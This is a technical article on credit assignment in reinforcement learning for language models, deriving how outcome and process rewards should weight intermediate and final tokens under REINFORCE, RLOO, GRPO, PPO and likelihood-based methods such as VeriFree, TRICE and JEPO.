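# Credit assignment between intermediate and final outputs in reinforcement learning for language models

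## Language-model outputs, rewards and the policy gradient

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and an update to the network's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score usually depends on the final result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether software passes its tests. But most of what a current model generates comes before the result. It may write out its reasoning, describe a picture, query a search engine, or draft a text and revise it. A training method needs a rule for how much the score on the result should raise or lower the probability of this earlier text. Researchers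 call this the credit assignment problem.

### Intermediate and final outputs

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_L)$ the tokens of an output. At each position the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling program draws one token, appends it and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole output is therefore a product:

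$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. The action is the next token, and the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far.

Now cut the output in two, with an intermediate output $z$ before the cut and a final output $a$ after it. Grouping the same factors gives

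$$\pi_\theta(z,a\mid x)=\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z).$$

This factorization follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds whether or not the model uses $z$ to reach $a$. For a question about an image, $x$ contains both the image and the question, and *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) splits the first factor into one factor per reasoning step. The two factors usually come from a single network, as *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes for rationales and responses, so an update meant for the answer can also change how the model writes $z$.

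The people training a language model have to decide where its intermediate output ends and its final output begins. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The tags let a program find the boundary, and part of the reward depends on the model following this format.

### Rewards and REINFORCE

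A rollout is one complete output sampled during training, and a reward function $R(x,y)$ assigns it a number. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate worked examples, the reward was a correctness score plus a format score. To score correctness, a program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran the model's code against test cases. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions.

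The aim is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. One cannot simply differentiate the reward, since a program that checks an answer has no derivative with respect to the network's parameters. But the parameters affect $J$ only through the probabilities of the outputs. Written as a sum, $J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)$, and the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the gradient of that sum back into an average over samples:

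$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

This is the policy gradient, which REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) estimates from rollouts. Each of the $L$ terms in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes one sampled token more likely, and the same $R$ sets how far to move for every term. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the same result for a model that acts in an environment. The environment's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out, so text returned by a search engine or another tool contributes no gradient term of its own.

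Many versions of the policy gradient weight each token by its return, the sum of the rewards from that token onward. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) places the reward $R$ on the last token the model generates and gives every earlier token zero. With this placement and no discounting of later rewards, the usual setting for language models, every token's return equals $R$. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats the entire output as a single action.

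### Baselines: RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1 it strengthens every token of a correct rollout, even on a question that the model nearly always gets right, and learns nothing directly from a failure. Subtracting a baseline $b$ helps:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward $R$ leaves the average update unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output. The probabilities of all outputs sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and the baseline's average contribution, which is $b$ times that sum, is also 0. The difference $R-b$ estimates the advantage of the output. An action's advantage is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward from the state in which the model took it.

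REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, samples $G$ rollouts for one prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as each rollout's baseline:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

RLOO's baseline leaves out the rollout's own reward, so it is independent of that reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts RLOO among the most popular advantage estimates for language models. In the version in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), $A_i$ multiplies the summed log-probability of the reasoning and the answer together.

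Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. It compares a rollout with the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Without the division by the standard deviation, this is RLOO up to a constant factor. The division changes how much each question counts. With 16 rollouts, each correct one has an advantage of 1 if 8 are correct, but about 3.9 if it is the only one. Lambert describes this as a bias toward questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, and reports a proposal to remove it by dropping the standard deviation. He also sees a drawback to that change, because a rare success on a hard question may be the most useful rollout in the batch. If all the rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero under either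 method and the model learns nothing from the question.

### The credit-assignment problem

Suppose a bar chart shows a firm's sales in four quarters as 40, 55, 35 and 60 units, and the question is how much sales rose from the third quarter to the fourth. The correct answer $a^*$ is 25. The model describes the chart, reasons about it and then answers. Training uses four rollouts.

| Rollout | Description | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
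|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Subtracts the second quarter, not the third | 5 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | 25 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 3 | Reads the third bar as 45 | Correct, given the misreading | 15 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Correct | Arithmetic slip in 60 − 35 | 35 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

In rollout 1, the description is accurate, but the reasoning picks the wrong bar and the answer is wrong. The update multiplies every token's gradient by the same negative number, so it makes the accurate description less likely. In rollout 3, the update makes a correct subtraction less likely.

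Credit is more accurate across the group as a whole. If the correct descriptions in rollouts 1, 2 and 4 are identical, their RLOO advantages add up to +0.33, while the misreading in rollout 3 has −0.33. Uniform credit is therefore noisy but not wrong on average. To see how noisy it can be, suppose rollout 2 instead misreads the last two bars as 40 and 65, an error of five units in each, and still answers 25. Its reward is still 1, so this misreading gets an advantage of +1, while the two remaining correct descriptions have −0.67 between them. More rollouts average out this noise but require more computation. The same problem arises with tool use. *TRACE* (2026) observes that a final reward can rank a successful attempt above failed ones but cannot separate the useful tool calls within one attempt from the redundant or harmful ones.

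Longer responses make the averaging harder. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that a typical response in the chat training of 2022 and 2023 was around 500 tokens long, while DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, averaged some 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's training rollouts at 32,768 tokens and later at 65,536. R1-Zero still learned with a single advantage for all the tokens in a response, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

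Agents, which call tools over many turns, produce even longer records. A turn is one model response in an exchange with a tool, an environment or a user. In *Interlock* (October 2026), the average attempt ran to about 84,300 tokens, 28 turns and 42 tool calls, and one in twenty exceeded 171,000 tokens. Those attempts supplied examples for supervised training. *Long-MDR* (October 2026) instead describes reinforcement learning, with a context of 128,000 tokens and a limit that rose from 25 to 75 turns over 25 training steps. Zhang estimates, from a rough scaling argument rather than a measurement, that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times worse over 100 turns than in a single response. The exact figure is uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that the ratio is worse over many turns.

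### PPO, value functions and the KL penalty

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is older than GRPO and was used to train early chat models. Of the basic algorithms, only PPO can give different tokens in a rollout different advantages. It does this with a second network, called a value function, which is often as large as the policy and predicts at every token how much reward is still to come.

In rollout 1, suppose the value function predicts a 0.7 chance of success throughout the description and 0.1 once the reasoning has picked the wrong bar. One way to compute an advantage is to subtract the prediction from the final reward. The description and the mistake then both get −0.7, and the tokens after the mistake get −0.1, so this estimate doesn't distinguish the mistake from the description. Another way is to take the change in the prediction from one token to the next, which gives the description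 about 0 and the mistake −0.6. This second estimate locates the mistake only if the predictions are accurate, and inaccurate predictions bias the update. PPO implementations usually blend the two estimates with a parameter $\lambda$, where 1 gives the first and 0 the second.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences between chat responses with different values of $\lambda$, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1 toward 0. Across their experiments, which also covered summarization, a plain policy gradient using the first estimate beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. This method still subtracts a learned prediction as its baseline. A learned model of human preferences scored each complete response, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

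PPO also limits the size of each update. An implementation often takes several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, during which the policy drifts away from the one that produced them. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time, and maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right).$$

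Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$ if the advantage is positive, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ if the advantage is negative, so training stops pushing the token's probability further in that direction. This restrains the policy update but adds no information about which tokens were responsible for the reward. GRPO keeps this clipping and drops the value function.

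A KL penalty also keeps the model close to a reference model, often a copy from before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Many implementations subtract $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, whereas GRPO normally includes the penalty in the training objective. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 for R1-Zero, and according to Lambert, many projects that train reasoning models now omit the penalty.

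### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final output, for example 1 if $a=a^*$ and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores an intermediate output, or one step of it. For rollout 1 in the table, a process reward could give the description full marks and the subtraction none, regardless of the final answer.

The names are less clear when a trained model supplies the score. An outcome reward model, as Lambert defines it, predicts at every token whether the final answer will be correct, so it scores intermediate tokens even though its training labels come only from outcomes. A process reward model scores each step as it ends, traditionally as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert cautions that these labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it helps reach the answer, so a true but useless remark about the chart would count as correct.

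DeepSeek used neither kind of trained model for its reasoning tasks because it found that large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit the models' errors. A rule that compares two numbers is harder to exploit, but it cannot score the description.

Scoring the intermediate output leaves open which tokens the score should train. To stop DeepSeek-R1 from mixing languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This reward depends only on $z$, but DeepSeek added it to the reward for the result, and GRPO applied the total to every token, including those of the answer. GRPO also has a version for step-by-step rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later ones. If the description and the reasoning that follows it had separate rewards, this version would train the description's tokens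 on both rewards and the reasoning's tokens only on the reward for the reasoning.

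## Which reward should reach which tokens

The rule that each part of an output trains only on its own reward and later ones is older than GRPO and comes from differentiating the expected reward. In the bar-chart example, take the description as $z$ and, to keep the algebra short, count the reasoning as part of $a$. A process reward $r_z(z)$ scores the description, for example 1 if it matches the data behind the chart. A second reward, $r_a(z,a)$, is 1 if the answer is 25. The notation also allows for a reward that compares the answer with the description. Training maximizes the expected total,

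$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_z(z)+r_a(z,a)\right].$$

### The two-part policy gradient

Written as sums over all possible descriptions and answers, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\Big[r_z(z)+\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\,r_a(z,a)\Big].$$

The description's reward stands outside the inner sum because no choice of $a$ can alter it. The product rule then gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_z \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\Big[r_z(z)+\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\,r_a(z,a)\Big]+\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\,r_a(z,a).$$

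The first term is the effect of writing different descriptions. The second is the effect of answering differently while the descriptions keep their present frequencies. Replacing each $\nabla\pi$ with $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns both back into averages over rollouts:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[(r_z+r_a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+r_a\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\right].$$

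Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so every description token has weight $r_z+r_a$ and every answer token has weight $r_a$. These weights are the returns from the previous section, which textbooks also call rewards-to-go.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, mostly treated tasks in which each output gets its reward at once. He extended the method to episodes with a single reward at the end, and remarked that if rewards arrive along the way, there is a potentially better way to assign credit than giving their sum to every step. He left out the details. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the general result, now called the policy gradient theorem:

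$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s d(s)\sum_u \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(u\mid s)\,Q(s,u).$$

Here $u$ is an action, $d(s)$ measures how often the policy reaches state $s$, and $Q(s,u)$ is the expected reward that follows $u$ in that state. The formula contains no derivative of $d(s)$, so an update to the answer doesn't need to correct for changes in the model's descriptions. The description's own term already accounts for those changes.

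*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to any computation that can be drawn as a graph of random and deterministic steps, with arrows showing which steps feed into which. Its rule multiplies the gradient of each random step's log-probability by the sum of the rewards that the step influences (the paper uses costs instead of rewards). In the chart example, $z$ influences both rewards, but $a$ does not influence $r_z$. One of the paper's examples has three random steps in a row with rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The first step's weight is $r_1+r_2+r_3$, the second's is $r_2+r_3$ and the third's is $r_3$. Description, reasoning and answer would follow the same pattern if each had a reward.

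If the outcome reward is the only one, $r_z$ is zero and both parts have the weight $r_a$. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models this way in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, multiplying the reasoning term and the answer term by the same reward minus the same baseline. Uniform credit then gives a valid estimate of the gradient, even if it is noisy. The two parts need different weights only once the description has a reward of its own. If the reward depends on $\theta$, as with rewards based on the model's probability of a known answer, the gradient also has a term for the reward's derivative.

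### Giving the description's reward to the answer as well

Many implementations add the rewards up and apply the total to every token. For the answer tokens this puts in an extra term, $r_z\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,z)$. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[r_z(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\mid z}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big]\Big]=0,$$

by the same argument that makes baselines harmless. In effect, the extra $r_z$ acts as a baseline of $-r_z$ for the answer. The average update stays the same, but in any one rollout the term is usually not zero. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of its introductory course on reinforcement learning, makes the same point about past rewards in general: the terms have zero mean and nonzero variance, so they only add noise, and removing them reduces the number of rollouts that training needs.

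Four rollouts on the chart illustrate the noise. The true values for the last two quarters are 35 and 60. Each advantage below is a reward minus the group's mean.

| Description | Answer | $r_z$ | $r_a$ | Summed: every token | Separate: description tokens | Separate: answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Correct | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Reads the last two bars as 40 and 65 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
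| Reads the third bar as 45 | 15 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The description tokens have the same advantages either way, since both rewards apply to them, but the answer tokens' advantages differ. With one summed advantage, the wrong answer in the second rollout has a weight of 0 because the good description offsets the bad subtraction, so the answer tokens contribute nothing to the update. Separate treatment gives that answer −0.5 and discourages it. In the third rollout, the description is wrong, but the answer is right and follows from it, so separate treatment encourages the subtraction.

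The effect of summing the advantages can be calculated exactly in a simplified model where the description has no influence on the answer, a single parameter sets the log-odds of a right answer, and right and wrong answers are currently equally likely. The gradient of the answer's log-probability is then +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and the true gradient of the success rate is 0.25. Multiplying by the separate advantages in the table gives 0.25 for all four rollouts. The summed advantages give 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, which have the same mean, but each rollout's estimate is 0.25 too high or too low. This example favors separate treatment, because real models have many parameters and their descriptions do affect their answers. But if good descriptions lead to right answers, summing tends to be even worse, because a useful baseline would lower the answer's advantage after a good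 description, and summing raises it.

The noise is easiest to see when all the answers in a group are wrong. Suppose a group has four samples, all with wrong answers, and two of the descriptions are correct. Every answer gets the same $r_a$, so separate treatment gives the answer tokens an advantage of zero. The summed advantage is +0.5 for the wrong answers that follow correct descriptions and −0.5 for the others, so it makes some wrong answers more likely. Groups with identical outcomes are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong.

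### Withholding the answer's reward from the description

The opposite change, training the description on $r_z$ alone, is not harmless. It removes the term

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_a\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\right],$$

which measures how a change in the descriptions would change the success rate. Its average is zero only if no small change in the descriptions would affect the success rate.

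Suppose the model can describe the chart in two ways. A brief description earns $r_z=1$ and leads to a right answer 20% of the time. A detailed one contains a small error in the title, earns $r_z=0.8$, and leads to a right answer 90% of the time. The expected total rewards are 1.2 and 1.7, so the full gradient favors the detailed description. Training the description tokens on $r_z$ alone favors the brief one, and more rollouts only make that result more certain. If the description has no separate reward, withholding $r_a$ leaves its tokens with none.

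OpenAI's *Extra Material* gives the course's proof about past rewards and explains why it does not extend to future ones. The proof holds the reward fixed and averages over the next action. Once the state is known, a past reward gives no further information about that action, so the action still follows the policy's probabilities and the average gradient is zero. Holding a future reward fixed does change the action's probabilities. Accurate descriptions are more common among rollouts that end in a right answer than the policy's own probabilities would predict, and the description tokens should be trained on that difference.

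Dropping later rewards can still be reasonable if the rewards are suitably structured. In *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer network that computes a logical function of many bits, such as whether an even number of them are negative, in a chain of small steps. The exact gradient weights each step by its own reward and all later ones, but they kept only the step's own reward. They argued that this reward is considerably more important than the others for training the step, because whether the step is correct depends only on two values from the step before. Each step is also checked against what the network actually wrote before it, so an early mistake does not make a later step count as wrong. A network that computes every step correctly maximizes all the rewards at once, so ignoring the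 later ones loses nothing at that optimum. Under a condition they verified for three such functions, they proved that one update with this rule is enough to learn the entire chain. A chart description has no such guarantee, because it can score well and still leave out what the question needs. Some methods nevertheless withhold the outcome reward, for example to keep it from shaping the model's written reasoning.

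### Baselines that depend on the intermediate output

Williams required a baseline to be independent of the output that it helps to train, given the network's weights and its input. For the answer tokens the input includes the description, so their baseline may depend on it. Schulman and colleagues state the general condition: each random step may have its own baseline, which may use anything that the step does not influence. The two-part gradient then becomes

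$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[(r_z+r_a-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+(r_a-c(x,z))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\right].$$

The usual choice for $c(x,z)$ is the expected value of $r_a$ given the description. Suppose the model answers correctly 75% of the time after an accurate description and 25% of the time after a misreading. The answer tokens in the table would then have advantages of +0.25, −0.75, +0.75 and −0.25. The wrong answer after an accurate description now receives a larger penalty than the one after a misreading, because the model was more likely to answer correctly.

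This kind of baseline doesn't work for the description tokens. Subtracting from their weight both $r_z$ and the expected $r_a$ given the description would give every description an average advantage of zero, so the model would not learn which descriptions are better.

PPO's value function can supply a baseline that depends on the description $z$, because it makes a prediction at every token, including the last token of the description. GRPO's group mean can't, since each rollout in the group has its own description and the mean averages over all of them. The group mean is still a valid baseline for the answer, but a coarser one. Sampling several answers after the same description would give a direct estimate but require more generation. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, describe this range of choices, in which a value function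 that takes more variables into account averages over fewer. The value function for the answer can use the prompt, the description, or anything else that does not come after the answer.

A better-informed baseline doesn't always reduce variance. According to Schulman and colleagues, the lowest-variance baseline for a single parameter is the average reward with each outcome weighted by its squared gradient. This equals the expected reward if the size of the gradient is unrelated to whether the answer is right, but in the one-parameter model above, the rarer outcome has the larger gradient. At a success rate of 75%, using the expected reward of 0.75 as the baseline gives four times the variance of a baseline of 0.5, and a baseline of 0.25 removes the variance altogether. The average update is the same for all three baselines, which differ only in how many rollouts are needed to estimate it.

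### Where dividing by the standard deviation breaks the result

All of this holds for advantages that only subtract a baseline. The group mean is a slight exception because it includes the rollout's own reward, but Bay and Yearick and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show that this only multiplies the RLOO advantage by the constant $(G-1)/G$.

GRPO's division is different because the standard deviation it divides by depends on the answer whose tokens it scales. For example, the model could answer the first rollout in the table again from its correct description while the other three stay fixed. If the new answer is right, the four totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If it is wrong, they are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Before the division, the description's reward adds 0.5 to the weight of the answer tokens in both cases, so it cancels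 on average. After the division, it adds 0.71 if the answer is right and 1.15 if it is wrong. In the one-parameter model with even odds, the average contribution is −0.11 instead of zero. The total update still favors the right answer, but the contribution from $r_z$ now favors the wrong one. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language, which GRPO applied to all tokens, including the answer's, is therefore unbiased for the answer tokens only before the division. The size of the bias in that training run is unknown.

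Computing the answer's standard deviation from $r_a$ alone keeps the description's reward out of the answer's update, but dividing by it still changes the objective. Bay and Yearick show that, for rewards of 0 and 1, this division is the only step in GRPO's advantage that changes what training optimizes. In large groups, GRPO increases $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for each question instead of the success rate $p$, a result they credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. A small gain in $p$ therefore has a weight of 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5%. The formula assumes rewards of 0 or 1, so it doesn't directly apply to a total that can be 0, 1 or 2.

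GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises the relative weight of lopsided groups, but evenly split groups still count for more. Bay and Yearick derive the size of the whole update as the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong rollouts. If that difference is equally large in both groups, a 7–1 split has about 66% of the weight of a 4–4 split, compared with 44% without the division. Accounts of this effect sometimes overstate it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, uses a 7–1 split as its example and describes GRPO as loudest on such nearly decided questions. The one rollout that differs from the rest does get a larger advantage, about 2.6 in size, compared with 1 for every rollout in an evenly split group, but the other seven get only about 0.4 each.

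Whether that is a fault depends on the goal of training. Using the Big-Math solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division increases the share of the gradient going to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. They also simulated training on 6,000 questions, each represented by a single adjustable probability of success. GRPO improved on the hardest questions, while the version without the division stalled on them. The simulation leaves out interactions between questions, so it is better evidence for the mathematics than for a recommendation to keep the division.

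GRPO as originally written has a second normalization, which divides each rollout's update by its length in tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes removing both normalizations and calls the result Dr. GRPO. In a test on mathematics questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong responses became substantially shorter because greater length no longer reduced the penalty on each token. When an output has two parts and the update is divided by the total length, a long description also weakens the update to the answer that follows it, regardless of the quality of either.

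Some implementations discard groups in which all the rewards are equal, which introduces a milder distortion. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that among the remaining, mixed groups, the group mean is a biased estimate of the success rate, and the bias grows as the success rate moves away from one half. On a question that the model solves 10% of the time, the mean over mixed groups of four is about 29%. The result is narrower than the title suggests, since the paper limits it to mixed groups. With centered rewards, the discarded groups would have contributed nothing anyway, so dropping them changes how much each question counts but not the direction of its average update.

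### Shared weights

Giving the two parts different rewards separates their tokens but not their parameters. The same network writes both, and the update adds the two gradients together. If a step of size $\eta$ trains an answer $a$ with advantage $A$, the log-probability of any description $z'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z'\mid x).$$

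This is zero only if the two gradients are orthogonal. In the table's second rollout, the wrong answer was 35, which is also the correct value of the third bar. An update that makes 35 less likely as an answer may also make it less likely in the description, even though the description received no penalty.

The two-part gradient is still correct despite these side effects, because it is the direction in parameter space that raises the expected total reward fastest, including all effects on both parts. But withholding reward from one part of the output does not guarantee that it stays unchanged. If the description receives no reward, updates to the answer can still change it, and no term in the gradient reflects whether that change helps.

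In some older work, each step has its own parameters. This is true of every random step in the three-step example of Schulman and colleagues. In the network that Lyu and colleagues analyzed, each position has its own column of attention weights, so training one step doesn't change the others, and all of them can improve in the same update. Williams handled shared weights by imagining one copy of the network for each moment in time, all with equal weights, and adding up the updates to the copies. A language model generating token by token also shares its weights across steps, so the thousands of tokens in a rollout all adjust the same weights, though their advantages may differ.

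## Rewarding reasoning by the probability of a known answer

Checking a sampled answer against $a^*$ gives only a pass or a fail. A training program that already has $a^*$ can skip the sampling, place $a^*$ directly after the model's reasoning, and compute how probable the model finds it there. In this section $z$ stands for everything before the answer, so in the bar-chart question it covers both the description and the reasoning. For a known answer of $T$ tokens,

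$$p(z)=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}c_t(z),\qquad c_t(z)=\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid x,z,a^*_{<t}).$$

The network computes all $T$ factors in one pass without generating any text. Training then needs only questions with reference answers, which exist for many subjects where no program can check an answer.

### VeriFree: the probability as the reward

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use $p(z)$ itself as the reward and call the method VeriFree. If only the exact string $a^*$ counts as correct, $p(z)$ is the expected outcome reward once the reasoning is fixed. With the reward's own derivative included, the gradient is

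$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z[p(z)]=\mathbb{E}_z\left[p(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+p(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\right].$$

The first term trains the reasoning, and the second makes the known answer more likely after it. The update has the same average as one that uses a sampled answer, but it is less noisy. Suppose the model writes two kinds of reasoning about the chart equally often, and the answer 25 has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. A sampled reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25, while $p(z)$ has a variance of 0.16. The reduction in variance is smaller when the reasoning already includes a final answer, because $p(z)$ is then close to 0 or 1 and sampling the answer adds little noise.

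A leave-one-out baseline can reduce the noise in the first term but not in the second. The second term always uses the known answer $a^*$ rather than one sampled from the policy, so its gradient does not average to zero, and subtracting a baseline would bias it.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 46.9%, 63.5% and 67.2% after training with VeriFree. When a separate model judged the answers during training, the scores were 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9%.

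Rewarding only the probability of the exact reference string can undervalue reasoning that leads to an equivalent answer, such as 1.6 instead of 8/5. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the mathematics training data, results improved slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead proposes scoring a sampled answer by how probable it makes the reference answer, so a differently worded answer can earn partial credit.

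### Reasoning as a latent variable

Statisticians call a quantity latent if it belongs to the process behind the data but is missing from the data. A set of questions and answers leaves out the reasoning in this way. The model's overall probability of the known answer averages over all the reasoning it might write:

$$\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,p(z).$$

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, trained a model to maximize the logarithm of this sum. They assumed that the reasoning fully determines the answer, in which case the gradient is

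$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x,a^*)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(z\mid x,a^*)$ is the distribution of the model's reasoning among outputs that reach $a^*$. The model therefore learns from its own successful reasoning, but on a hard question such reasoning is rare. Their algorithm, TRICE, keeps one piece of reasoning in memory for each question. At every visit it samples a new one, stores it if it reaches $a^*$, and otherwise trains on the old one if that was correct.

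The logarithm matters because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, using the plain probability as the reward gives that question a hundredth of the weight it would get with the log-probability. The logarithm gives a small gain in success rate a weight of 2 when the success rate is 50% and 20 when it is 5%. The corresponding weights for GRPO were 2 and about 4.6, so the logarithm shifts training further toward hard questions.

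TRICE reached 74.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when training only a prefix of input vectors for Google's PaLM 2-M. STaR, an earlier method that also trains on successful reasoning, reached 53.5% and never found correct reasoning for about a fifth of the training questions. Sampling four times per question and training on the successes beat both, at 77.9%. TRICE did better than this sampling method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, with 72.8% against 64.6%.

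### JEPO: a lower bound on the log-probability

JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), the method of Tang and colleagues, avoids the search for successful reasoning. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)=\log\mathbb{E}_z[p(z)]\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z)].$$

JEPO maximizes the right-hand side. Writing it as $\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\log p(z)$ and applying the product rule gives

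$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z)]=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log p(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\right].$$

The first term is REINFORCE with $\log p(z)$ as the reward for the reasoning. The second is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text. Here the text is the known answer, placed after the model's own reasoning.

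The two sides are equal only if all the reasoning that the model might write makes $a^*$ equally probable. With the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 from the chart, the true value is $\log 0.5=-0.69$ and the bound is $-1.20$. Averaging $n$ samples inside the logarithm closes part of the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)}=\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\left[\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(z_i)\right].$$

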